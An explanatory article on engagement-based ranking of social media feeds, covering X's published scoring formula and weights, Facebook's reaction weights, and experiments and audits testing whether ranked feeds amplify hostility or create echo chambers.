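# Social media feeds ranked for engagement, and feeds and content designed for connection

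## Ranked feeds and the two charges against them

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Most large platforms order the feed by engagement-based ranking. Software estimates how likely a given user is to like, reply to, share, watch or otherwise react to each post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. For example, someone who always watches dog videos to the end is shown more of them.

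Critics charge that ranking feeds for engagement fills them with hostile posts about political opponents and surrounds people with posts they already agree with. Researchers have tested both charges. They have also built alternative feeds that move hostile posts down, promote posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of, add opposing views, or let users set the goal of the ranking.

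### From newest-first to ranked feeds

Early feeds needed no prediction because they were reverse-chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most experiments on ranking use such a feed as their baseline. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), which compares six ways of filling a feed, treats it as a minimal rule, with no personalisation and no weight for popularity. Newest-first order is still not neutral, because it favours accounts that post all day, and it does not keep viral posts out. Twitter's feed before 2016 is roughly what people mean by a "chronological feed", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, and that feed also included whatever the accounts a user followed had retweeted.

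Facebook switched to a ranked feed in 2009 and Twitter in February 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed*. Instagram announced the same change a month after Twitter, citing the volume of posts. Its 400 million monthly users were sharing about 80 million photos a day, and, according to Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016), people missed an average of 70 percent of their feeds. The new order would depend on how likely the user was to be interested in a post, the user's relationship with the poster and how recent the post was. Instagram promised that every post would still be there, but that means little to a user who stops after the first 30 percent, because the order determines which posts they see. Owen (2016) reported that the ranked feed reached all users that June.

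Twitter's change had a more visible commercial side. The company was in financial trouble and courting advertisers, who had complained that their tweets got lost in the newest-first timeline, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines*. A Twitter engineering manager reported that people who used the ranked version tweeted and retweeted more.

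At first, ranking mostly sorted posts from accounts the user followed. TikTok's For You page largely drops that limit and draws on posts from anyone, and the Knight First Amendment Institute says Facebook and Instagram are partway through the same shift. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns both apps, told investors that pictures and videos from the company's AI models would join posts from friends and from creators whom users do not follow. Facebook still has a newest-first view under a button labelled "Following", as Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains, but users have to look for it.

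### Why an advertising business ranks by reactions

Advertising made up $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 98 percent, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026). The advertisements sit between posts, so a user who scrolls for longer passes more of them. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, named two drivers of revenue, engaging experiences for users and the company's skill at making money from that engagement. Time spent on Instagram had grown by more than a tenth in a year, which Li attributed largely to better recommendations. The number of advertisements shown had risen 14 percent, partly because of higher engagement.

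A program can't use revenue to choose the next post for a user, because nobody can trace next year's advertising income back to a single post. A like or a reply arrives within seconds and belongs to one post, so platforms use reactions as a proxy for the goals they can't measure at that scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives this as the reason nearly every platform ranks for engagement, and adds that engineers know the proxy is imperfect and supplement it with other rules. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users design for themselves, notes that engagement-ranked feeds consistently hold attention better than chronological ones, and that even Reddit, long known for a fairly simple feed, adopted them.

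Stated preferences are what users say they want to see, as opposed to what their clicks and replies suggest. A man who watches every car crash video to the end, but would say in a survey that he wants fewer of them, has a stated preference that his viewing record contradicts. Both charges against ranking arise from this gap. They can hold even if nobody at the company wants angry or flattered users, because anger and flattery produce reactions and the ranking counts reactions.

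### Hostility and agreement

The out-group means the people on the other side of a divide, such as a rival football club's fans. In research on feeds, it is usually the supporters of the other political party.

The hostility charge is that people react strongly to posts that attack the out-group, so a feed ranked by reactions shows them more of these attacks. Some of this material is rage bait, which is content made to provoke anger so that people react to it, such as a video of a cook boiling an expensive steak to draw thousands of objections. *The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait* (Oxford University Press, 2025) traces the term to a 2002 post on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, where it described a driver's reaction to another driver flashing their headlights to get past. It later became slang for viral tweets. Oxford chose the term after a public vote by more than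 30,000 people, and its use had tripled in the year before. The term covers only part of the hostility charge, since many people who post angrily about the other party are sincere.

Critics fear that ranked feeds increase affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. This gap can grow even if opinions on policy don't change. For example, a mother is affectively polarised if she would be upset if her son married a supporter of the other party, but couldn't name a policy on which she and the bride differ.

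The agreement charge starts from the fact that people also like and share what pleases them, including sycophantic content, which pleases them by agreeing with what they already believe. For example, a page is sycophantic towards followers who wash up by hand if it keeps telling them that dishwashers are a waste of money. A feed full of such posts becomes an echo chamber, where people meet mostly views like their own.

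This worry is older than ranked feeds. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, described the "Daily Me", a newspaper tailored to one reader's tastes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the idea into a warning in *Republic.com* (2001), arguing that citizens who choose only congenial news end up hearing echoes of their own voices, and that democracy needs them to come across things they did not choose. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser blamed software rather than readers. He recalled that conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed after the site registered that he clicked more often on liberal friends' links. People still confuse the two ideas. An echo chamber can form through the accounts people choose to follow, whereas a filter bubble comes from software that selects posts for them. Returning a feed to newest-first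 order will not fix a problem caused by whom people follow.

The two charges suggest opposite remedies. If the agreement charge is right, people have too little contact with the other side, and the natural remedy is to add more. If the hostility charge is right, they have too much contact, or too much of a bad kind, and it would make sense to reduce it. Researchers call this contact cross-cutting exposure, which means seeing content from or about the out-group, such as a brother-in-law's post praising the candidate you voted against.

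The conflict between the two charges is partly a matter of how posts are classified. A post has an author, a subject and a tone, and the charges are based on different ones. For example, four posts might appear in the feed of Ruth, a hypothetical American who votes Democratic.

| Post in Ruth's feed | Hostility charge | Agreement charge |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow Democrat mocks Republican voters | Fits | Fits |
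| A fellow Democrat praises the party's health plan | Does not fit | Fits |
| A Republican insults Democratic voters | Fits only if any partisan hostility counts | Does not fit |
| A Republican makes a civil case for lower taxes | Does not fit | Does not fit |

A post in which an ally attacks opponents supports both charges, because it flatters Ruth's side and is hostile to the other. A researcher who sorts posts by author will count it as echo-chamber material, while one who sorts by subject will count it as cross-cutting exposure, so two studies of the same feed can report opposite trends without either being mistaken. Both charges can also be true of the same person, since Ruth may see Republicans in her feed every day but hardly ever see one she could like.

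The table also shows how a remedy can fail. Adding posts by Republicans could bring Ruth more civil arguments about tax, or more insults. Removing every attack on Republicans could leave her with only praise for Democrats. Bridging-based ranking tries to avoid both outcomes by promoting content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. For example, cyclists and drivers in a town's Facebook group might both like a post about a broken pedestrian crossing.

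### Three questions that need separate evidence

Arguments about feeds often confuse three questions: what a feed shows, how it affects people's attitudes, and whether a different feed would do better. Evidence on one does not settle the others. Ruth's feed may contain far more angry posts than a newest-first feed would without changing her attitudes, either because she scrolls past them unmoved or because her opinion of Republicans became fixed years ago. Ranking may also do no more damage than newest-first order while a third design improves on both, which could not be learned from a study that compares only the first two.

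Researchers usually study the third question by re-ranking, which means changing the order of posts that a platform has already selected, and sometimes removing or adding posts. For example, they might move a cousin's wedding photo above an argument about parking. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) lists the usual changes as moving posts up, moving them down and editing their content. Researchers can make all of these changes through a browser extension while the user scrolls, so they do not need the platform's cooperation.

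One recent experiment tested all three questions on the same people. William Brady and colleagues gave about 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform that allows custom feeds, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that after the election the engagement-ranked feed showed 57.3 percent more political posts than the newest-first feed. The researchers also found that people with the engagement-ranked feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the other party, though this doesn't show that they disliked it more themselves. The third feed, which gave less prominence to the most extreme accounts, showed less divisive material than the engagement-ranked one, and its users enjoyed the platform more.

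### How to read the effect sizes

The standard tool for measuring affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Suppose Ruth gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 30, a gap of 50 points. If she gives Republicans 32 after some weeks with a different feed, the gap falls to 48, so her polarisation has fallen by 2 points. It would also have fallen by 2 points if she had kept Republicans at 30 and lowered Democrats to 78, which few people would consider an improvement. It therefore matters whether a study reports the gap or only the rating of the out-group. A mean change of 2 points could also mean either that everyone moved by 2 or that one person in ten moved by 20 while the rest did not change.

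To compare results measured on different scales, most studies use the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of a measure across people. Adult men's heights have an SD of about 7 centimetres, so a change of 0.03 SD in height is about 2 millimetres. If thermometer gaps in some sample had an SD of 30 points, 0.03 SD would be 0.9 points. A person in the middle of the range who shifted by 0.03 SD would pass about 1 percent of the others, a change too small for a friend to notice.

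Effects given in standard deviations (SD) are comparable only if the SDs measure variation in the same thing. If one study finds that a feed's posts were 0.2 SD angrier and another finds that its users' attitudes moved by 0.03 SD, the first SD is the variation among posts and the second is the variation among people. Dividing one number by the other therefore can't show that most of the anger "wore off".

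Detecting small effects also requires large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.03 SD at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a plain comparison of two groups needs about 17,000 people in each. With 1,000 in each, the smallest effect it can detect with the same reliability is about 0.13 SD. Surveying everyone beforehand as well as afterwards reduces the required numbers, often by a lot. A null result from a small study may therefore mean only that the effect was not large. The range of effects consistent with the data is more informative than the word "null". A range from −0.02 to 0.02 SD comes close to ruling out an effect, while one from −0.2 to 0.2 SD is too wide to show whether there is one.

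Whether 0.03 SD is large enough to matter depends partly on how many people it affects. Meta told investors in July 2026 that its largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised the number of sessions on the app by 0.15 percent. No user would notice that either, but 3.6 billion people use at least one of the company's apps each day. A tiny shift in how voters feel about one another might likewise add up across a country or over years. It might also fade within a month, and an eight-week trial cannot show which would happen.

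## How an engagement score is computed

X has published the code that ranks its For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. The code ranks posts by a score, which is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will react to the post in various ways.

X, then called Twitter, released an early version of its ranking code in 2023. On 10 January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new version within a week and monthly updates after that, and X's engineers published it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. On 15 May X added a small trained model that outsiders could run, and on 13 August it released the weights it actually uses. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told TechCrunch that the August release contained the central code that fetches posts, ranks them for each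 user and assembles the feed, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. It also included the filters for content that may break X's rules.

### From thousands of candidates to a ranked list

When Ruth, the hypothetical Democrat, opens the app, the software loads the list of accounts she follows and a record of the posts she has recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in the notes to the May release. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts Ruth follows. A program called Phoenix searches for posts from accounts she doesn't follow.

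Phoenix has to search the whole platform quickly, so it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a person or a post. One network turns Ruth's history into an embedding, and another does the same for each post. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. If Ruth has spent the week liking photos of vegetable gardens, a stranger's complaint about slugs may be among them. A stranger's post that Phoenix doesn't keep at this stage can't reach her feed, however high it would have scored later.

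The search yields a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, Ruth's own posts, posts she has seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted.

The remaining posts go to the ranking model, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's AI company xAI. For each post, the model uses Ruth's history to estimate the probability of each action she might take. The May notes list fifteen actions. Four are complaints: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The other eleven include liking, replying, reposting, following the author and lingering over the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, which has separate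 predictions for copying a post's link and sending the post in a private message, for example.

X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, so the model learns what makes a post relevant from records of what people did. The model scores each post separately, so a post's score stays the same whatever else is in the batch, and X can store it for reuse. If Ruth refreshes within three minutes, the software may draw on the same pool of scored posts, so her new feed can look much like the old one.

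### The formula and its weights

The next step combines the predictions into one number:

**Score = Σ (weight × P(action))**

P(action) is the predicted probability, from 0 to 1, that this user will take the action, and Σ means adding up over all the actions. Complaints have negative weights. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the weights in the August code, including these:

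| Action by the user | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 (20 for a post by a mutual follow) |
| Quote (repost with a comment) | 5 |
| Send in a private message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click | 0.4 |
| Look at the post, per second | 0.004 |
| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
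| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The trade publication Social Media Today gives the same four penalties, rounded to whole numbers. The model predicts viewing time in seconds and the other entries as probabilities. If the viewing estimate enters the sum in seconds, 25 seconds of expected viewing adds 0.1, as much as a 20 percent chance of a like.

X introduced the higher reply weight for mutual follows, meaning two people who follow each other, in July 2026. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the ranking had lacked data on who follows whom back, so friends had appeared less often in people's replies, which had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Hutchinson, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, 2026). In August, Bier called the change a "15x boost" and said it had reduced rage bait, which the reply predictor had been promoting,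 according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

The "15x" boost only quadruples the reply weight, because the code adds 15 to the normal weight of 5 instead of multiplying it by 15. The boost applies only to a friend's original posts, not to reposts or replies. It also multiplies only the predicted chance of a reply, so a friend's holiday photo that Ruth would like but not answer gains little.

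### Adjustments after the sum

Before the weighted sum becomes the final score, X multiplies it by 0.75 for strangers' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that replies and reposts from accounts Ruth follows get the same reduction, so only original posts from those accounts keep their full score.

Another adjustment stops one busy account from filling the feed. Each further post by the same author in a batch loses part of its score, and the documentation site Mintlify gives the formula:

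**multiplier = (1 − floor) × decayⁿ + floor**

Here n is the number of posts by that author already higher in the ranking. With the August settings (a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25), the author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent and the third about 44 percent. No post keeps less than 25 percent. The penalty applies within a batch, so an author who spreads posts over the day may avoid it.

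If a post's predicted complaints outweigh everything else, its sum is negative. The software compresses negative sums into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive sum. To help newcomers get seen, it also moves one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

In a further step, the software looks for posts on nearly the same subject among roughly the top 150. It weighs each post's score against its similarity to the others, using a setting that runs from 0, where only variety counts, to 1, where only the score counts. In August the setting was 0.65. The software then sorts the chosen posts by score and takes the top 50.

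Ruth sees about 35 of these posts. The other 15 are spares in case some fail a separate check, made after the ranking, of whether X may show them. 26 of the rules in this check apply only when Ruth does not follow the author, so X can hide a post from her that it shows to the author's followers. Finally, X inserts the advertisements and may move posts again to avoid placing an advertisement beside something its buyer would object to.

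### Two posts compete for a place in Ruth's feed

Suppose a stranger posts that anyone who still votes Democratic should be ashamed, and Ruth's friend Tom posts that he is moving back to town. Ruth and Tom follow each other. The probabilities below are invented, the weights are from August, and the example leaves out viewing time and the rarer actions.

| Action | Weight | Stranger's provocation: probability | Adds | Tom's news: probability | Adds |
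|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Quote | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.086 | 0.0005 | −0.022 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.234** | | **0.083** |

The stranger's discount lowers the provocation's score from 0.234 to about 0.175. Without the mutual bonus, it still scores more than twice as high as Tom's news, although Ruth is five times as likely to like Tom's post. Nearly all of the provocation's score comes from the 5 percent chance that she will reply, and the formula adds the same amount whether her reply would be approving or angry.

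With the bonus, the reply weight for Tom's post rises to 20, so a 1 percent chance of a reply adds 0.2 instead of 0.05. The post's score becomes 0.233, which moves his news above the provocation, although Ruth's interests and the two posts haven't changed.

The penalties can also reverse the order because their weights are large. Without the bonus, the provocation would fall below Tom's news if the chance of Ruth tapping "not interested" rose from 0.2 percent to about 0.5 percent. A one-in-a-thousand chance that she would report it would subtract 0.234 and wipe out its score. Small errors in predicting rare complaints can therefore change a score as much as large errors in predicting likes.

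### Why one reply does not equal ten likes

After the August release, many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the mistake. The weights multiply predictions about one user, and the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. If Ruth's neighbour reports the provocation, the formula does not subtract 234 points from its score in everyone's feed. The report may still affect the post in other ways, such as through X's moderation or the model's training data.

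For the same reason, a reply is not worth ten likes, even though its weight is ten times as large. For Tom's post, a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply each add 0.05 to the score. Foreground Digital reports that, according to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. People rarely copy links, so without a large weight that prediction would barely affect the ranking. Which action matters most in a typical feed depends on the typical probabilities as well as the weights.

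The weights still reflect a value judgment, and no fact about Ruth determines them. Without the mutual bonus, Tom's news would outrank the provocation only if the reply weight were below about 1.7. A company might raise that weight to encourage lively conversation, or lower it so that users close the app in a good mood. Engineers can test which setting keeps people scrolling longest, but someone must first decide that longer scrolling is the aim. The formula can also be used for other aims, because a platform can add a term for anything it can predict, including how a user would answer a survey.

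### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to report how Facebook scored these interactions. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without comment earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. Multipliers raised or lowered these points according to how close the two people interacting were.

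Facebook's researchers found that the change had side effects, and warned that misinformation and hostile material were unusually common among heavily reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards attacks because attacks now spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80 percent negative, though the party may have had other reasons for becoming more negative.

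*How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a Washington Post analysis based on internal documents and interviews with employees. From 2017, an angry reaction counted five times as much as a like, as did the other reaction emojis. Facebook cut this to four times in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. In September 2020, Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not fall.

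That last result matters most for the hostility charge, because it suggests that a platform can stop rewarding one sign of anger without much harm to its own interests. The result comes from the company's internal analysis, which outsiders can't repeat. The remedy also depended on a button that identified anger. X has no angry button, so furious and kind answers both count as replies, and cutting the reply weight would reduce the reward for both.

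### How X's weights have moved

Twitter's 2023 formula had the same form as the present one but different weights. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a document in the code that gave a reply 27 times the weight of a repost, or 75 times if the post's author answered the reply. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports these figures. By August 2026, an ordinary reply had only five times the weight of a repost. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that X had come to value replies less, because the weights also account for how common each action is.

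The treatment of viewing time has changed more clearly. The 2023 formula appeared to ignore how long a user would look at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this, arguing that ranking by such involuntary signals promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 formula rewards viewing time, but gives it a small weight. In October Musk described new models that would better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X had not explained how it would introduce the models or how much they would count.

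X has also kept adjusting the August numbers. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who reads every release with the help of an AI model, traces the changes up to early December 2026. The penalty for "not interested" grew in four steps, from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, and that of a click fell from 0.4 to 0.274. If the other weights in the example stayed the same, the provocation would now score about 0.160 and Tom's news, with the mutual bonus, about 0.248. The gap between them would have grown by about half, from 0.058 in August to 0.088.

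On 19 November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and the December release checks for these labels among the top 200 candidates for a feed. According to X's description, the ranking ignores predicted replies to a post labelled as reply bait. That label would remove the 0.25 that predicted replies add to the stranger's provocation, so its sum would be negative and it would rank near the bottom. Mick thinks the measure is probably live but could not confirm it, because X has not published the final switch.

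The same release contains a measure that X has built but not turned on. A stranger's post would lose 70 percent of its score if its reposts exceeded 7 percent of its likes, or if people clicked its link unusually often. The measure's name is "negativity", so X's engineers apparently see a high ratio of reposts to likes as a possible sign of negative content. The measure would also lower the scores of posts that people share without enjoying, such as flood warnings.

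### What the published code leaves out

Outsiders can check the arithmetic for Ruth's two posts, but they can't obtain the real probabilities. Those come from a model that X trains on its users' behaviour, so nobody can tell from the formula whether the model has learned that Ruth answers insults. X has published neither the training data nor the full model, and the model in the May release is a miniature with two layers. The 2023 code also lacked the data, the trained model and key settings, as CSMaP complained. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the newer releases bring clarity, because the role of the Grok model in choosing posts remains unclear.

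The code also doesn't show which experiments X is running. It contains a mechanism that can withhold a fixed share of posts from users so that X can measure the difference. The published setting is zero, but the setting for some users may differ on a given day. X also hasn't published what happened to people's feeds after each change of weights, so Bier's statement about rage bait lacks the kind of before-and-after figures that Facebook's staff collected.

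X offers users a tool called "Under the Hood", which Social Media Today covered when it launched in August. It shows them any labels on their account or posts that might limit how many people see them. According to Pensler, only users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can use it. Ruth could use it to check whether X might be limiting how many people see her posts, but not to find out why the stranger's insult appeared in her feed.

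## Why hostile posts rise in the ranking

In the worked example, the stranger's provocation outranked Tom's news because the model predicted that Ruth would answer it. Critics believe the same thing happens across whole platforms, in four steps. People react more to hostile posts than to mild ones. The ranking model learns this from records of what people did. It then places hostile posts higher, so more people see them and react. Authors notice which posts spread and write more like them.

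The best evidence is about where the feed places posts. An audit of Twitter in 2023 found considerably more anger in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. Researchers know less about how the ranking model came to favour angry posts, and least about how much users have changed what they write.

### Hostile posts draw reactions

For years, the evidence that hostility draws reactions came from counting shares. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the opposing political side was associated with 67 percent higher odds of a share.

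Studies of this kind are now of historical interest, because a correlation between attacks and shares has several possible causes. The ranking may have shown the attacks to more people, or the politicians who attack most may have the keenest followers. Guesses about the cause can be wrong. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or through their own subscriptions, although many people had suspected that the site's recommendations led them there step by step (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

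An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only what people see. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues asked 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. One of the four described the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The extension gave every post and comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1. For a randomly chosen group, it hid everything that scored 0.2 or more, meaning that at least two people in ten would probably find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This low threshold caught snappish remarks as well as vicious ones. The hiding lasted six weeks and cut exposure to toxicity by about as much as the difference between a typical user and one of the 2 percent who normally saw the least.

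People used the platforms less. On Facebook they spent about 9 percent less time a day, saw fewer advertisements and clicked on fewer of them. An index that combined time, reactions, posts and advertising fell by 0.054 SD across the three platforms, with the largest drop on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. An effect that small is hard to measure precisely with 742 people. Some of the lost time went to other sites, such as Reddit, so a company that cleans up its feed may lose part of its audience to a rival.

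Hiding posts also leaves people with less to read, which could itself shorten a visit. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, the researchers showed 4,120 survey participants posts of varying toxicity and recorded whether they clicked to open the comments. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to click. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts in a later task. Participants wanted more money for some toxic posts, which suggests that they had clicked on things they would rather not have read. They did not want more for others, so the researchers call the effect on welfare mixed.

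The 9 percent fall seems to conflict with Facebook's experience, since its staff saw no drop in activity after they stopped rewarding the angry reaction. The results may differ because Facebook reordered its feed, so other posts moved up to replace the angry ones, whereas the extension only removed posts.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues measured the effect of Twitter's ranking. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets of the ranked feed while an overlay kept the participant from reading them. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They did not collect advertisements.

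Each participant then rated about twenty tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, rated the same emotions in themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, and said whether its author expressed hostility to the other side and whether they now felt better or worse about each side.

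Every participant rated both feeds, so angry people following angry accounts can't explain the differences between them. The table gives the average change from the newest-first feed to the ranked one, in standard deviations of the newest-first ratings.

| What participants rated | Change in the ranked feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
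| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Strength of left or right leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |

The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. They tested 26 outcomes, and every result that was significant at the usual threshold remained significant after a correction for testing so many. They also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the text of the tweets, and its ratings gave results in the same direction as the readers' ratings.

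Readers reported that ranked tweets made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, since a platform that wants people to come back has a reason to please them. Twitter's ranking therefore seems to have favoured emotional posts in general. Among political tweets, anger rose by far the most.

However, the comparison changes two things at once, because only the ranked feed included strangers' posts. According to the blogger thezvi's *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), Twitter said in 2023 that about half of the For You feed came from followed accounts. Some of the extra anger may have come from including strangers' posts. If they brought most of the hostility, restricting Ruth's ranked feed to the accounts she follows would remove most of it.

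Seconds after reading each tweet, participants reported how it had affected their feelings. Someone who has just read a Republican's insult may well say that it made them feel worse about Republicans, but may forget it within hours. The audit can't show whether such reactions add up to a lasting change in attitude.

The participants were also younger than Twitter's users in general, and more of them were Democrats (56 percent, against 43 percent in a national survey). This probably matters less for the main results, which held among left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, except that left-leaning users did not feel significantly better about their own side. A larger limitation is that X has since replaced the ranking model, so the effect sizes in the table describe the old system.

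### What users said they wanted

The increase in anger might be harmless if readers wanted it. Ruth, for example, may follow a hundred accounts and prefer their angrier posts, although she has no button for saying so. The ranking would then show her what she would have picked herself.

Participants' stated preferences count against this explanation. Overall, they liked the ranked selection of tweets slightly better than the newest-first one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets in the ranked selection less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

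Economists often trust behaviour over surveys, with some reason here. A participant may say in a questionnaire that they don't want to see quarrels because that seems the respectable answer, then enjoy one that evening. The prices people named for reading unpleasant posts in the toxicity experiment are harder to dismiss, because naming a price is less likely to be a show of good taste. Even in that experiment, only some of the toxic posts put people off.

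The researchers used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted such tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want them, then kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, weaker partisanship and less hostility between the parties.

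Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. Ruth's feed would lose the Republican who insults Democrats but keep the Democrat who mocks Republicans. The new selection also did no better than Twitter's at improving readers' feelings about the other side. On this evidence, ranking by stated preferences makes feeds less hostile partly by showing readers more of what they already agree with.

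The tie-breaking method made a large difference. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores. If Ruth says yes to 14 of her 20 tweets, the scores can't determine which ten she sees. The researchers at first chose among tied tweets at random. When they instead favoured those without hostility, the selection contained much less hostility towards the out-group and did not increase posts from the reader's own side. A ranking rule can therefore serve a second aim and still follow people's wishes almost as closely.

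Nobody used either version as a feed. The researchers calculated both from answers they already had, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked about half of the tweets, so participants who rejected their opponents' posts may have done so because the posts they saw were rude. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones that the same people would accept.

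Politics may also be a special case. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work by Agan and colleagues on racial and religious groups on Facebook, where engagement ranking showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. People may favour their own race by reflex and correct for it when asked to think, whereas many favour their own party on purpose.

### Replies and personal values

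The 2023 audit recorded what the ranking selected but did not trace the cause. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause in how people react. They studied 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and the posts available from accounts they followed.

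The researchers asked participants about their personal values, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed. They used only posts from accounts the participants followed, so strangers' posts can't explain the result, although they might explain the earlier audit's.

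The researchers used rank correlations to compare people's values with the values their feeds promote. Suppose Ruth orders the 19 values by how much they matter to her, and a second list orders them by how strongly the ranking promotes them. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with a person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
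|---|---|---|
| Posts available from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

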